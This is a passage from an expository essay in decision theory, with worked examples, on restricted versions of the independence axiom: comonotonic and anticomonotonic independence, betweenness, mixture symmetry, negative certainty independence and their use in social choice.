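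The two mixing conditions are needed as well, as rank-dependent utility shows. In this theory, as in cumulative prospect theory, the weight of a prize depends on its rank. A chance p of a prize x, with the worst prize as the alternative, scores f(p)u(x), where f turns probabilities into weights. If the best prize has utility 1 and x for certain is as good as a chance p of it, then u(x) = f(p). Mixing both with the worst prize keeps them equally good only if

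f(αp) = f(α)f(p).

When prizes vary continuously, this must hold for every p, so f(p) is a power of p. The condition for the best prize makes 1 − f(p) a power of 1 − p. Only f(p) = p satisfies both, so the score is expected utility.

Burghart, Epper and Fehr (2014), in *The Two Faces of Independence*, divide independence into only two parts, betweenness and homotheticity. Betweenness makes indifference curves straight. A homothety is a scaling towards a fixed point, and mixing with the worst prize scales the probability triangle towards one corner. Homotheticity means that this scaling doesn't affect the ranking, so every indifference line is a scaled copy of another, and scaling a line gives a parallel line. Weighted utility, the earlier example, satisfies betweenness but not homotheticity.

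### Comonotonic acts and Choquet expected utility

For acts, a restriction can instead depend on whether two acts tend to pay well in the same states. Two acts X and Y are **comonotonic** if there are no states s and t for which X pays more in s than in t while Y pays less in s than in t. They are **anticomonotonic** if there are no states s and t for which both acts pay more in s than in t. A constant act is both comonotonic and anticomonotonic with every act.

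Schmeidler's comonotonic independence of 1989 requires that if an act X is as good as a sure outcome x, then

αX + (1−α)C ~ αx + (1−α)C

whenever X and C are comonotonic. He worked in Anscombe and Aumann's setting, so the payoffs can be written as utilities. The restriction excludes hedges, which someone who doesn't know the probabilities of the states might value.

With weak order, monotonicity and continuity, comonotonic independence leads to Choquet expected utility. In place of probabilities, this theory has a weighting function W. It gives the impossible event weight 0 and the certain event weight 1, and never gives a larger event less weight than a smaller one that it contains. Weights need not add up. The score of an act with non-negative utilities is

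∫₀^∞ W(X ≥ t) dt,

where X ≥ t is the event that the act pays at least t.

Suppose two states each have a weight of 0.3 and their union has a weight of 1. The act (4, 2) pays 2 units in both states and another 2 in state 1, so its score is 2 × 1 + 2 × 0.3 = 2.6. The table compares the score of a sum of two acts with the sum of their scores.

| Acts | How they vary | Sum of their scores | Score of their sum |
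|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) and (4, 2) | Comonotonic | 0.6 + 2.6 = 3.2 | (6, 2) scores 3.2 |
| (2, 0) and (0, 2) | Anticomonotonic | 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2 | (2, 2) scores 2 |

The first pair is additive because all the acts involved pay more in state 1, and every such act is scored by the same linear formula, 0.3x₁ + 0.7x₂. For acts that pay more in state 2, the score is 0.7x₁ + 0.3x₂. The acts in the second pair are scored by different formulas, and each pays in the state where the other doesn't. Their sum pays 2 in both states, which removes the uncertainty that lowers each act's score.

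The chooser values (2, 0) and (0, 2) at 0.6 each, but values an equal mixture of the two, which gives 1 for certain, at 1. This preference for hedging is called ambiguity aversion. Choquet expected utility can represent it, and so can explain Ellsberg's paradox, in which people prefer bets with known probabilities to bets with unknown ones.

### The anticomonotonic restriction

Principi and colleagues study the opposite restriction, which requires the same conclusion only when X and C are anticomonotonic. With weak order, monotonicity and mixture continuity, this axiom implies subjective expected utility, just as full independence does. They had first expected it to give another characterisation of Choquet expected utility.

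The two-state example violates the axiom. Since (2, 0) is as good as a sure 0.6, the axiom requires that mixing each of them half-and-half with (0, 2) give equally good acts. But the mixtures are (1, 1), which scores 1, and (0.3, 1.3), which scores 0.3 + 1 × 0.3 = 0.6. If the chooser mixes in the comonotonic act (4, 2) instead, the results are (3, 1) and (2.3, 1.3), which both score 1.6.

For a Choquet score, the restriction excludes every kind of ambiguity aversion. Suppose two events can't both happen. One act pays 1 if the first event happens and nothing otherwise, and another does the same for the second event. These acts are anticomonotonic. If their scores add, the weight of the combined event is the sum of the two separate weights, so all the weights are probabilities.

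The general theorem doesn't assume a Choquet score. Let I assign a number to every act, with finitely many states and any real payoffs, and suppose that

I(X + Y) = I(X) + I(Y) whenever X and Y are anticomonotonic.

Principi and colleagues prove in three steps that this equation then holds for all X and Y.

The act that always pays 0 is anticomonotonic with itself, so I(0) = I(0) + I(0), which gives I(0) = 0. An act X and its opposite −X are also anticomonotonic, because one pays less wherever the other pays more. They add up to 0, so I(−X) = −I(X).

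If acts X and Y are comonotonic, X + Y is higher wherever Y is higher, so X + Y and −Y are anticomonotonic. Their sum is X, so I(X) = I(X + Y) + I(−Y) = I(X + Y) − I(Y), which rearranges to I(X + Y) = I(X) + I(Y).

**All other acts.** List the states in any order. Every act is the sum of a part that never falls along the list and a part that never rises. For example, X = (0, 3, 1) is the sum of (0, 3, 3) and (0, 0, −2), and Y = (2, 0, 3) is the sum of (0, 0, 3) and (2, 0, 0). X and Y are neither comonotonic nor anticomonotonic, but each pair of these four parts is one or the other. Write X↑ and Y↑ for the parts that never fall, and X↓ and Y↓ for the parts that never rise. Then

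I(X + Y) = I(X↑ + Y↑) + I(X↓ + Y↓)
= I(X↑) + I(Y↑) + I(X↓) + I(Y↓)
= I(X) + I(Y).

The first line holds because X↑ + Y↑ and X↓ + Y↓ are anticomonotonic. In the example, these sums are (0, 3, 6) and (2, 0, −2). The second line splits each sum into its two comonotonic parts, and the third recombines X↑ with X↓ and Y↑ with Y↓.

Comonotonic additivity can't replace anticomonotonic additivity in this proof because X and −X are not comonotonic unless X is constant. In the two-state example, (0, 2) scores 0.6 but (0, −2) scores −1.4. The full Choquet formula gives losses different weights from gains, so negating an act's payoffs can change the size of its score as well as the sign.

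If I is also continuous or monotonic, additivity makes it linear, and the result extends to infinitely many states. Every bounded act lies between acts with finitely many different payoffs, whose scores can be made arbitrarily close. Principi and colleagues leave open whether anticomonotonic additivity implies full additivity for infinitely many states without continuity or monotonicity, though they don't expect it to.

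### From additive scores to preferences

To use this proof for the theorem about preferences, we need a suitable score for each act. We fix a good outcome M and a bad outcome m, and consider acts whose outcomes all lie between them. By monotonicity and continuity, each act X is as good as a mixture pM + (1−p)m for some p, which we use as its score. If Y has score q, and X and Y are anticomonotonic, the axiom lets us replace X with its sure equivalent in the mixture αX + (1−α)Y. We can then do the same for Y, because a constant act is anticomonotonic with every act. The mixture's score is therefore αp + (1−α)q.

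This is linearity for mixtures of anticomonotonic acts, with scores between 0 and 1, whereas the three-step proof uses addition and payoffs of any size. To close the gap, we can shift the scale so that a constant act strictly inside the range scores 0. Mixing with a constant act is always allowed, and mixing X with this one, giving X weight α, multiplies the score of X by α. We can then score any larger act by shrinking it until it fits within the range and multiplying the result back up.

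A limited range of payoffs therefore weakens orthogonal independence but not the anticomonotonic axiom. With payoffs between $0 and $5, the earlier chooser who prefers acts nearer to (10, 10, 10) satisfies orthogonal independence but violates the anticomonotonic axiom. For this person, the act (5, 0, 0) is as good as a sure $1.34. Mixing each payoff half-and-half with $5 gives (5, 2.5, 2.5) and a sure $3.17. The anticomonotonic axiom requires these to be equally good, but they score about 162.5 and 160. Mixing halves each payoff's distance from $5, which halves the linear term in the score but quarters the quadratic one, so differences that cancelled before mixing no longer cancel.

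The contrast between the comonotonic and anticomonotonic restrictions also appears in measuring financial risk. A rule with no discount for diversification values a portfolio at the sum of the values of its parts. If a monotonic rule that values sure amounts at face value is additive in this way for all comonotonic risks, it can be any of a large class called distortion risk measures. If it is additive for all anticomonotonic risks, where diversifying helps most, it must be the expected value. Principi and colleagues prove a similar version of de Finetti's bookmaking argument for subjective probability.

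They also conjecture, but have not proved, that several of these results need only an even smaller set of cases, namely pairs of acts in which at least one act takes its best value in every state, or at least one takes its worst value in every state.

The anticomonotonic restriction does weaken some other axioms. Convexity requires that if X ~ Y, every mixture of the two is at least as good as X. For Choquet expected utility, imposing convexity only on anticomonotonic acts allows more preferences. In Principi and colleagues' example, a number is drawn between 0 and 1, and an event's weight depends on its length λ. The weight is 0 if λ is at most one half, and ½√(2λ − 1) if λ is between one half and 1.

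X and Y both pay 2 if the number is below 0.5. X also pays 1 between 0.5 and 0.58, while Y pays 1 between 0.58 and 0.66. Each scores 0.2, but their half-and-half mixture scores about 0.14, so convexity fails. The chooser still satisfies the restricted axiom, which doesn't apply to this pair because both acts pay more below 0.5 than above 0.66.

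## Restricted forms that admit more than expected utility

Other restricted forms of independence allow preferences that expected utility rules out. Economists who propose them usually accept part of the case for independence, such as the idea that tossing a coin between two equally good lotteries neither helps nor harms. They give up the rest because it rules out the choices people usually make in the Allais problems.

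### Betweenness

Betweenness concerns only mixtures of the two lotteries being compared:

if F ~ G, then αF + (1−α)G ~ F for every α between 0 and 1.

*An Axiomatic Characterization of Preferences under Uncertainty* (Dekel, 1986) also requires a mixture of a better and a worse lottery to rank strictly between them. Under continuity and strict dominance, the versions with and without this requirement are equivalent.

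Dekel defends betweenness partly because it excludes two tastes that cause problems. The first is finding a mixture worse than either of the strategies in it. Some games have an equilibrium only if the players randomise between equally good strategies, and a player with this taste would refuse. The second is finding a coin toss between F and G better than both. Someone with this taste has a reason to toss again once the coin has landed, and Green showed in 1987 that a series of choices can lead them to a lottery dominated by the one they started with.

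Betweenness keeps the part of independence that makes indifference curves straight in the probability triangle, but not the part that makes them parallel. The lines can therefore have different slopes, as long as they don't cross inside the triangle. If two crossed, transitivity would make all the lotteries on both lines equally good.

Dekel builds a score by treating each line separately. Label a line v if it contains the lottery that gives the best prize with probability v and otherwise the worst. Now ignore the other indifference lines and fill the triangle with lines parallel to this one. These are the indifference lines of an expected-utility maximiser, whose utility for prize x can be written u(x, v), with 0 for the worst prize and 1 for the best. Every lottery on the original line then has expected utility v. Repeating this for each line gives a set of utilities for each level, and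 the score of a lottery p is the number v that solves

p₁u(x₁, v) + … + pₙu(xₙ, v) = v.

Expected utility is the special case in which the utilities are the same at every level.

### Weighted utility and disappointment aversion

The weighted utility theory that Chew proposed in 1983 has an explicit formula. Each prize has a positive weight w(x) as well as a utility u(x), and the score is

V(p) = Σ w(xᵢ)u(xᵢ)pᵢ / Σ w(xᵢ)pᵢ.

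This satisfies betweenness because the score of a mixture is a weighted average of the scores of its two parts. If the parts have the same score, so does the mixture.

The formula can produce the usual Allais choices, for example when the utilities of $0, $1 million and $5 million are 0, 0.95 and 1, and the corresponding weights are 1, 0.5 and 1.

| Lottery | Σ w u p | Σ w p | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
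| A: 10% chance of $5 million | 0.100 | 1.000 | 0.100 |
| B: 11% chance of $1 million | 0.052 | 0.945 | 0.055 |
| C: 89% chance of $1 million, 10% of $5 million | 0.523 | 0.555 | 0.942 |
| D: $1 million for certain | 0.475 | 0.500 | 0.950 |

The chooser picks A over B and D over C. No single utility for $1 million fits both choices, but here that utility depends on the level, v. *On the (Non-)Uniqueness of Random Non-Expected Utility* (Lin, 2026) gives the general formula, w(x)u(x) + (1 − w(x))v, which for $1 million is 0.475 + 0.5v. This utility is about 0.53 at the level of A and 0.95 at the level of D.

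The indifference lines of weighted utility, if extended, all meet at one point outside the triangle (Chew and Epstein 1989, *A Unifying Approach to Axiomatic Non-expected Utility Theories*). With these numbers, the point is at p₁ = −0.05 and p₃ = −0.95. The lines from there through D and A have slopes of 19 and about 1.1. The sides AB and CD have a slope of 10, which lies between the two.

Gul's 1991 theory of disappointment aversion also satisfies betweenness. It adds one parameter, β, to expected utility. A prize x whose utility is above the lottery's value v counts as (u(x) + βv)/(1 + β) instead of u(x), so such prizes count for less when β is positive. If u(x) = x, a lottery that pays $x with probability p and nothing otherwise is worth px/(1 + β(1 − p)).

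With β = 1, this explains a pair of choices that Kahneman and Tversky made famous. An 80% chance of $4,000 is worth $2,667, so the chooser prefers $3,000 for certain. But a 20% chance of $4,000 is worth $444 and a 25% chance of $3,000 is worth only $429, so the chooser prefers the chance of $4,000. Expected utility rules out this combination, because each lottery in the second pair gives a ¼ chance of playing the corresponding lottery in the first pair and $0 otherwise.

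Non-parallel indifference lines can make it harder to infer people's preferences from their choices. Suppose a researcher observes only how often a population picks each lottery. Gul and Pesendorfer proved in 2006 that if everyone maximises expected utility, these frequencies determine the distribution of preferences. Lin gives a short proof that starts from a single lottery p in the interior. The share of people who choose p over a nearby lottery p + εr is the share for whom moving in direction r is a loss. Observing this share for every direction reveals the distribution of slopes at p, which is enough because each person's slope is the same everywhere.

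Under betweenness, the same method gives the distribution of slopes at each lottery, but does not directly show which slopes at different lotteries belong to the same person. If half the population has steep lines at p and half has steep lines at q, these could be the same people or different ones. Lin proves that the distribution is still unique for disappointment aversion, but not for betweenness preferences in general. For weighted utility, it is unique with three prizes but can fail to be unique with four or more. So a theory may not be identifiable in this way even if its axioms are close to those of expected utility and it has only a few parameters.

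### Mixture symmetry

Someone might reject betweenness because they enjoy some randomness, or dislike it, and still not care which of two equally good lotteries gets the larger chance. In Chew, Epstein and Segal (1991), in *Mixture Symmetry and Quadratic Utility*, this becomes an axiom. **Mixture symmetry** requires that if F ~ G, then for every α below ½ there is some β between ½ and 1 for which

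αF + (1−α)G ~ βF + (1−β)G.

With continuity and strict dominance, β must be 1 − α, unless all mixtures of F and G are equally good. Suppose a ball drawn from an urn decides between F and G, and 30% of the balls are red. The axiom requires only that the chooser not care whether red leads to F or to G. They may still find the draw better or worse than receiving F outright.

Any score that is quadratic in probabilities satisfies mixture symmetry. Such a score has the form

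V(p) = Σᵢ Σⱼ pᵢpⱼφ(xᵢ, xⱼ), with φ(x, y) = φ(y, x).

Let B(F, G) be the same double sum with the probabilities of F in place of pᵢ and those of G in place of pⱼ. Then

V(αF + (1−α)G) = α²V(F) + 2α(1−α)B(F, G) + (1−α)²V(G).

Swapping the weights leaves the middle term unchanged, so the two mixtures' scores differ by (2α − 1)[V(F) − V(G)], which is zero when F ~ G.

The converse is more complicated, since betweenness preferences also satisfy mixture symmetry and most of them are not quadratic. Chew and colleagues assume continuity and strict dominance, and call a quadratic score proper if its ranking is not an expected-utility ranking. Their main results are:

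- **The chooser never dislikes mixing equally good lotteries.** Mixture symmetry then holds exactly when the ranking satisfies betweenness up to some level and has a proper quadratic score above it. Either part may be empty.
- **The chooser never likes mixing them.** The order is reversed, with the quadratic part below and the betweenness part above.
- **Some indifference set is flat.** This means that it has more than one member and contains every mixture of its members. The ranking can then have three zones, with a quadratic score at the bottom, betweenness in the middle and another quadratic score at the top. The chooser dislikes mixing in the bottom zone and likes it in the top one.

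If no indifference set is flat, the betweenness part disappears from the first two cases and the score is quadratic everywhere.

The zones are not just a product of the proof. Suppose that payoffs lie between 0 and 1, and let μ be a lottery's mean and s the mean of its squared payoff. One of the examples in the paper uses the score μ when μ is at most ½, and

4μ² + (2 − 4μ)s − ½

when μ is larger. The two formulas agree at μ = ½. Below that point only the mean matters, so betweenness holds. Above it, an even chance of ½ and 1 scores 1.125, and so does a 13/16 chance of 1 with 0 otherwise, but their half-and-half mixture scores about 1.133.

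For three prizes, the proof shows that indifference curves that are not straight must be conic sections (ellipses, parabolas or hyperbolas). By mixture symmetry, the midpoint between two equally good lotteries is the best or worst point on the segment joining them, unless the whole segment is equally good. Chew and colleagues connect this fact about midpoints to a property that only conics have.

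### Quadratic scores and orthogonal independence

The score v·p + c‖p‖² is quadratic in probabilities, with

φ(xᵢ, xⱼ) = ½(vᵢ + vⱼ), plus c when i = j.

The first part adds up to v·p because the probabilities sum to one, and the second adds up to c‖p‖². Every spherical score therefore satisfies mixture symmetry. In an equilateral triangle, a spherical score's curved indifference curves are arcs of circles, whereas those of other quadratic scores can be arcs of ellipses, parabolas or hyperbolas.

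The difference matters most when prizes can be any amount in an interval. Chew and colleagues prove that a quadratic score gives a continuous ranking exactly when φ is continuous. Continuity again excludes the spherical score unless c is zero, but many other quadratic scores, including the product of two expected utilities, have a continuous φ.

For example, suppose someone maximises the mean payoff times the mean square root of the payoff. This score respects dominance and is averse to risk. Consider lotteries with three equally likely prizes, and ignore the common factor of 1/9:

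| Shared prize | Score with $0 and $16 | Score with $4 and $9 | Preferred pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | 17 × 5 = 85 | 14 × 6 = 84 | $0 and $16 |
| $25 | 41 × 9 = 369 | 38 × 10 = 380 | $4 and $9 |

Replacing the shared $1 with $25 is an orthogonal shift, so the reversal violates orthogonal independence. The reversal is consistent with mixture symmetry, so mixture symmetry does not imply expected utility, even when combined with continuity, dominance and a full range of money prizes.

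Projective independence allows a smaller family than mixture symmetry. Chew, Epstein and Segal (1994) show in *The Projective Independence Axiom* that, with suitable continuity and monotonicity assumptions, it allows only weighted utility and scores that are quadratic in probabilities. Adding betweenness leaves only weighted utility.

Quadratic scores and weighted utility have a property in common. Suppose that F ~ F′ and G ~ G′, and that αF + (1−α)G ~ αF′ + (1−α)G′ for one α strictly between 0 and 1. Then the same holds for every α. For a quadratic score, indifference at one α means that B(F, G) = B(F′, G′), so the formula for mixtures gives both mixtures the same score at every α. For weighted utility, if F and G are not equally good, indifference at one α means that the total weights of F and G are in the same ratio as those of F′ and G′, which again makes the two mixtures equally good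 at every α. If F and G are equally good, betweenness makes all the mixtures equally good.

### Negative certainty independence

Many violations of independence involve a sure outcome. Dillenberger (2010), in *Preferences for One-Shot Resolution of Uncertainty and Allais-Type Behavior*, keeps the part of the axiom that they leave intact. Let δₓ again be the lottery that gives x for certain. **Negative certainty independence** requires that

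if F ≽ δₓ, then αF + (1−α)H ≽ αδₓ + (1−α)H

for every H and α. If the certainty of x is not enough to make it better than F, then x can't become better than F when mixing removes the certainty. The reverse is possible. Someone who prefers $3,000 for certain to an 80% chance of $4,000 may still choose a 20% chance of $4,000 over a 25% chance of $3,000. But someone who prefers the 80% chance must not choose the 25% chance of $3,000.

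Disappointment aversion satisfies the axiom when β is zero or positive. *Cautious Expected Utility and the Certainty Effect* (Cerreia-Vioglio, Dillenberger and Ortoleva, 2015) characterises all the preferences over money lotteries that satisfy the axiom together with weak order, continuity and a weak form of monotonicity. A chooser with such preferences has a set of utility functions, finds the sure amount that is as good as the lottery under each one, and values the lottery at the smallest of these amounts.

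This rule satisfies the axiom. If F ≽ δₓ, then F has at least the expected utility of x under every function in the set. The mixture of F with H therefore has at least the expected utility of the mixture of x with H under every function. Each sure amount is then at least as large for the mixture with F as for the mixture with x, so the smallest is too.

The rule also answers a question Dillenberger left open in 2010, whether a continuous, monotonic ranking can satisfy negative certainty independence and violate betweenness. An example uses two utility functions. One equals the amount of money, and the other rises by 1 per dollar up to $10, by 3 per dollar from $10 to $20, and by 1 per dollar after that.

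| Lottery | Sure amount, first function | Sure amount, second function | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| F: 75% chance of $20, otherwise $0 | $15.00 | $16.67 | $15.00 |
| G: 37.5% chance of $30, otherwise $10 | $17.50 | $15.00 | $15.00 |
| Half-and-half mixture | $16.25 | $15.83 | $15.83 |

The lotteries F and G are equally good, but each has its lowest amount under a different function. Mixing them raises both of these amounts, so the chooser prefers the mixture to either lottery.

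Dillenberger also relates negative certainty independence to risks that unfold over time. He assumes that the chooser evaluates a two-stage lottery by replacing each second-stage lottery with the sure amount they consider equally good, and that if all the uncertainty is resolved at once, they don't care at which stage. Under these assumptions, the axiom holds exactly when the chooser never prefers learning the outcome gradually to learning it all at once.

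The person with β = 1 values a 20% chance of $4,000 at $444 if a single draw decides it. Suppose instead that they must win a 25% draw and then an 80% draw. The second draw is worth $2,667 to someone who reaches it, and a 25% chance of $2,667 is worth $381. The overall chance is still 20%, but splitting it adds another possible disappointment. For a broad class of these preferences, enough stages arranged in the right way can reduce the value of any lottery almost to that of its worst prize.

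Theories without independence are often criticized because they can imply that people turn down useful information. Dillenberger proves that, under the same assumptions about two-stage lotteries, negative certainty independence holds exactly when perfect information is always at least as valuable as any other information. The criticism still partly applies, because people may prefer no information to partial information.

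### Pairs of axioms that lead back to expected utility

Someone who accepts two of these weaker conditions may have no room left to depart from expected utility. Chew and colleagues point out that no proper quadratic ranking satisfies betweenness. The reason is geometric. In any triangle of lotteries, the indifference curves of a quadratic score all have the same quadratic terms and differ only in a constant. They can be:

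- ellipses with the same centre,
- hyperbolas with the same centre and asymptotes,
- shifted copies of one parabola, or
- parallel straight lines.

Betweenness requires every indifference curve to be straight. This rules out the first three families, because only hyperbolas include any straight lines, and those are the two asymptotes, at a single level. The indifference curves must therefore be parallel lines, and applying this to the triangle formed by any F, G and H gives the full independence axiom.

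Dillenberger proves that negative certainty independence also excludes proper quadratic scores. The axiom implies that, for any three prizes, the indifference curve through the middle prize is straight. If a quadratic score had a straight indifference curve but its curves were not all parallel lines, the straight curve would be an asymptote. Hyperbolas on opposite sides of an asymptote bend in opposite directions, so on one side the chooser would find a mixture of two equally good lotteries worse than both, which the axiom rules out.

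Rank-dependent utility, in which a prize's weight depends on its rank, has no common ground with betweenness except expected utility, according to Chew and Epstein. Let f turn the chance of getting at least a given prize into a weight, and suppose that f has a positive, continuous derivative f′. The slope of an indifference curve in the triangle is

(u₂ − u₁)f′(1 − p₁) / [(u₃ − u₂)f′(p₃)].

On the edge between the best and worst prizes, p₃ = 1 − p₁, so the indifference curves have slope (u₂ − u₁)/(u₃ − u₂) at every point on it. Every upward-sloping line through the triangle reaches this edge, so if the indifference curves are straight, they all have this slope and are parallel.

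Dillenberger proves the same for rank-dependent utility and negative certainty independence. The axiom makes the curve through the middle prize straight and at least as steep as every other curve. Because the curve is straight, its slope at the middle prize equals its slope at the far edge, which requires f′(1) = f′(0). Because no other curve is steeper, f′(1 − p₁) can never exceed f′(p₃), so f′ never rises as the probability increases. Since f′ also has the same value at 0 and 1, it is constant, and the weights equal the probabilities.

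Not every pair has this effect. Masatlioglu and Raymond (2014), in *A Behavioral Analysis of Stochastic Reference Dependence*, study a model of loss aversion that is both quadratic and rank-dependent. In this model, the value of a lottery is its expected utility minus ½(λ − 1) times the average gap in utility between two independent draws from it. The model respects dominance for λ between 1 and 2. With λ = 1.5 and u(x) = x, an even chance of $100 and nothing is worth 50 − ¼ × 50 = $37.50. The rank-dependent formula with f(z) = (2 − λ)z + (λ − 1)z² gives the same answer, since f(½) = 0.375. Masatlioglu and Raymond show that these are the only preferences in both classes for someone who never prefers a mixture of equally good lotteries to the lotteries themselves.

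| Conditions combined | Preferences that remain |
|---|---|
| Betweenness and a quadratic score | Expected utility |
| Betweenness and rank-dependent utility | Expected utility |
| Negative certainty independence and a quadratic score | Expected utility |
| Negative certainty independence and rank-dependent utility | Expected utility |
| Negative certainty independence and betweenness | More than expected utility, such as disappointment aversion with β > 0 |
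| A quadratic score and rank-dependent utility | More than expected utility, such as the loss-aversion model |

The fifth row depends on a smoothness assumption. Dillenberger proves that only expected utility remains if the utilities u(x, v) in the betweenness formula are twice differentiable, with continuous and bounded derivatives. Disappointment aversion does not satisfy this assumption because its utilities have a kink where a prize is worth exactly as much as the lottery. An economist who assumes smoothness for convenience would therefore rule out the certainty effect that the axiom was meant to allow.

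### Fairness and social choice

Harsanyi applied independence to society's preferences in 1955. He assumed that each person ranks lotteries over social outcomes by expected utility, that society's ranking also satisfies the expected-utility axioms, and that society is indifferent between two lotteries whenever everyone is. It follows that social welfare is a weighted sum of individual utilities.

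Diamond objected to independence in 1967 with an example. A government has one indivisible good and two people, A and B, with equal claims to it. If giving it to A is as good as giving it to B, independence makes a coin toss between them no better than giving it to A. Many people think the toss is fairer. A judge took a similar view in a case about an 1841 shipwreck, after which the crew had put passengers out of an overloaded longboat. He said the crew should have drawn lots.

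Epstein and Segal (1992), in *Quadratic Social Welfare Functions*, keep expected utility for individuals but replace society's independence axiom with mixture symmetry and randomisation preference. Under randomisation preference, if society is indifferent between p and q but one person prefers p and another prefers q, society prefers an even chance of p and q to either one. They also assume continuity and a strong Pareto condition, under which society prefers p to q if someone does and nobody prefers q.

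These conditions hold exactly when society ranks lotteries by a quadratic function of individual expected utilities that increases in each person's utility and always favours an even mixture of two equally good but different utility distributions. A simple case, for positive utilities, is

W = λ Σᵢ uᵢ² + Σᵢ Σⱼ≠ᵢ uᵢuⱼ, with λ at least 0 and below 1.

At λ = 1, it would be the square of total utility, which gives the utilitarian ranking. For smaller λ, it ranks utility distributions by their squared mean minus a multiple of their variance across people.

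In Diamond's example, let the good be worth 1 to whoever receives it, and let λ = ½.

| Chance that A gets the good | Expected utilities of A and B | W |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 0.50 |
| 2/3 | (2/3, 1/3) | 0.72 |
| 1/2 | (1/2, 1/2) | 0.75 |
| 1/3 | (1/3, 2/3) | 0.72 |
| 0 | (0, 1) | 0.50 |

The case for mixture symmetry here is that a society with no preference between A and B would show bias if it preferred a two-thirds chance for A to a two-thirds chance for B. But a similar argument about three options would imply that randomising has no value. Suppose that p, q and r are equally good, and that swapping the chances of p and q must never matter, whatever chance r has. Setting r = q then makes every mixture of p and q equally good. Epstein and Segal reply that r can upset the balance between p and q. This is true when r is the same as q, but then the appeal to symmetry needs more care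 than the two-person example suggests.

The first of Harsanyi's two objections to randomising for fairness is that it would never stop. If A wins the toss, the government again faces a choice between giving the good to A and tossing a coin, and the same reasoning favours tossing again. Epstein and Segal answer that the situation has changed, because B has already had a fair chance. They evaluate what is left of the plan together with what might have happened, so a plan that was best at the start remains best.

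One of their examples has two people, one unit of health that can't be divided, and two units of money. Health adds 10 to a person's utility, and 0, 1 or 2 units of money add 0, 2 or 3. If welfare is u₁u₂, the best plan is to toss a coin for the health and give each person one unit of money. Suppose that person 1 wins. Keeping to the plan gives utilities of 12 and 2, whose product is 24, while giving all the money to person 2 gives 10 and 3, whose product is 30. A government that started afresh would break its promise. If it counts the other branch, in which the utilities would have been 2 and 12, the function it should use after the toss is

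u₁u₂ + 12u₁ + 2u₂.

The original plan now scores 172 and the change scores 156. This consistency requires society's ranking of the remaining options to depend on outcomes that can no longer happen. Someone who thinks that only the remaining possibilities should matter will reject the reply, and for them Harsanyi's objection remains unanswered.

Harsanyi's second objection is that chance already determines people's genes and circumstances. He asked why an official lottery should be fairer than this "great biological lottery". Epstein and Segal point out that, on Harsanyi's view, society should be indifferent between leaving people's genes alone and reshuffling them at random. On their own view, a reshuffle can make things worse if everyone had an equal chance before birth. The same reasoning applies to forcing a randomly chosen healthy person to swap organs with a patient whose organ has failed.

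This reply depends on when society starts counting chances. Suppose the army must draft one of two people who differ only in eye colour. If society is indifferent between them, it should hold a lottery. If it regards eye colour as the result of an earlier lottery, it could draft the green-eyed person by rule. The axioms do not determine which view is right, because the starting date and the initial weights on each person's welfare come from outside the theory.

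## Whether orthogonality has a meaning that justifies the axiom

Someone choosing between bets has no obvious reason to care about right angles. If orthogonal changes are special only in geometry, a theorem based on them is little guide to how people should choose. Chambers and Echenique concede that orthogonality can be hard to interpret. They suggest one reading based on hedging and another based on correlation, and they show how to derive orthogonality from a utility function.

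### Bets that pay in different states

The hedging reading applies to acts with no negative payoffs. For such acts, x·z is zero only if x and z never pay in the same state. An act z is then orthogonal to both x and y when it pays only in states where neither of them does. Chambers and Echenique infer that z is as good a hedge for x as for y, so adding it to both should not change the choice between them.

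Two such acts are always anticomonotonic, which means they vary in opposite directions. If x and z both paid more in state s than in state t, both would pay a positive amount in s, so x·z would be positive. Principi and colleagues showed that a score is linear if it is additive for all pairs of anticomonotonic acts, so the hedging reading might seem enough for expected utility.

It is not enough, because most anticomonotonic acts overlap. Suppose that f(x + z) = f(x) + f(z) whenever x and z are non-negative and pay in different states. Any act (x₁, x₂, x₃) is the sum of (x₁, 0, 0), (0, x₂, 0) and (0, 0, x₃), so

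f(x) = φ₁(x₁) + φ₂(x₂) + φ₃(x₃),

where φᵢ gives the score of an act that pays only in state i. Any functions φᵢ that are zero at zero satisfy the condition. For example, √x₁ + √x₂ + √x₃ gives (4, 0, 0) a score of 2, (0, 9, 0) a score of 3 and (4, 9, 0) a score of 5. If the states are equally likely, this is risk-averse expected utility. The score is not additive for the acts (1, 1, 1) and (3, 0, 0), which are anticomonotonic but overlap. They score 3 and about 1.73, while their sum scores 4.

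Additivity for functions that are never both non-zero at the same point has its own mathematical literature, which Sikorska distinguishes from the work based on inner products. Tradacete and Villanueva (2017), in *Valuations on Banach Lattices*, give the version for infinitely many states, in which a continuous score is an integral over the states of some function K(f(t), t) of the payoff f(t) and the state t. They also show that, in many function spaces, this additivity is equivalent to a condition on maximums and minimums. The condition is that two acts have the same total score as the pair formed by putting the higher payoff in each state into one act and the lower payoff into the other. For example, if an act's score is the sum of the square roots of its payoffs, (4, 1) and (1, 9) score 3 and 4, while (4, 9) and (1, 1) score 5 and 2, so both pairs total 7.

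For non-negative acts, then, the hedging argument supports no more than the sure-thing principle, which gives the same kind of score.

Orthogonality does not even ensure that an act hedges two others equally well, as Ellsberg's best-known example shows. An urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Many people prefer a bet that pays $100 on red, (100, 0, 0), to one that pays $100 on black, (0, 100, 0). The act (0, 0, 100), which pays on yellow, is orthogonal to both. When it is added to each bet, many people prefer (0, 100, 100) to (100, 0, 100). The yellow bet is a better hedge for black than for red, because a bet on black or yellow wins with a known probability of two thirds.

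### What the rotated axes add

Orthogonal independence also applies to acts that pay in the same states, such as (a, a, 0) and (b, −b, 0). If the score is a sum of functions φᵢ, additivity for this pair requires

φ₁(a + b) + φ₂(a − b) = φ₁(a) + φ₂(a) + φ₁(b) + φ₂(−b).

Suppose the functions have second derivatives. Differentiate both sides once with respect to a and once with respect to b. The right-hand side becomes zero because it is a function of a plus a function of b, so φ₁″(a + b) = φ₂″(a − b). Since a + b and a − b can be any two numbers, both second derivatives equal the same constant. Rotating the axes for two states by 45 degrees is therefore enough to make both functions quadratic, with the same curvature.

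The act (b, −b, 0) is a bet between two states, and (a, a, 0) raises the payoff by a in both. Under the equation, the bet changes the score by the same amount whether or not the chooser has the extra a. A risk-averse person who worries less about a given bet when they are richer will disagree, and hedging gives them no reason to change their mind.

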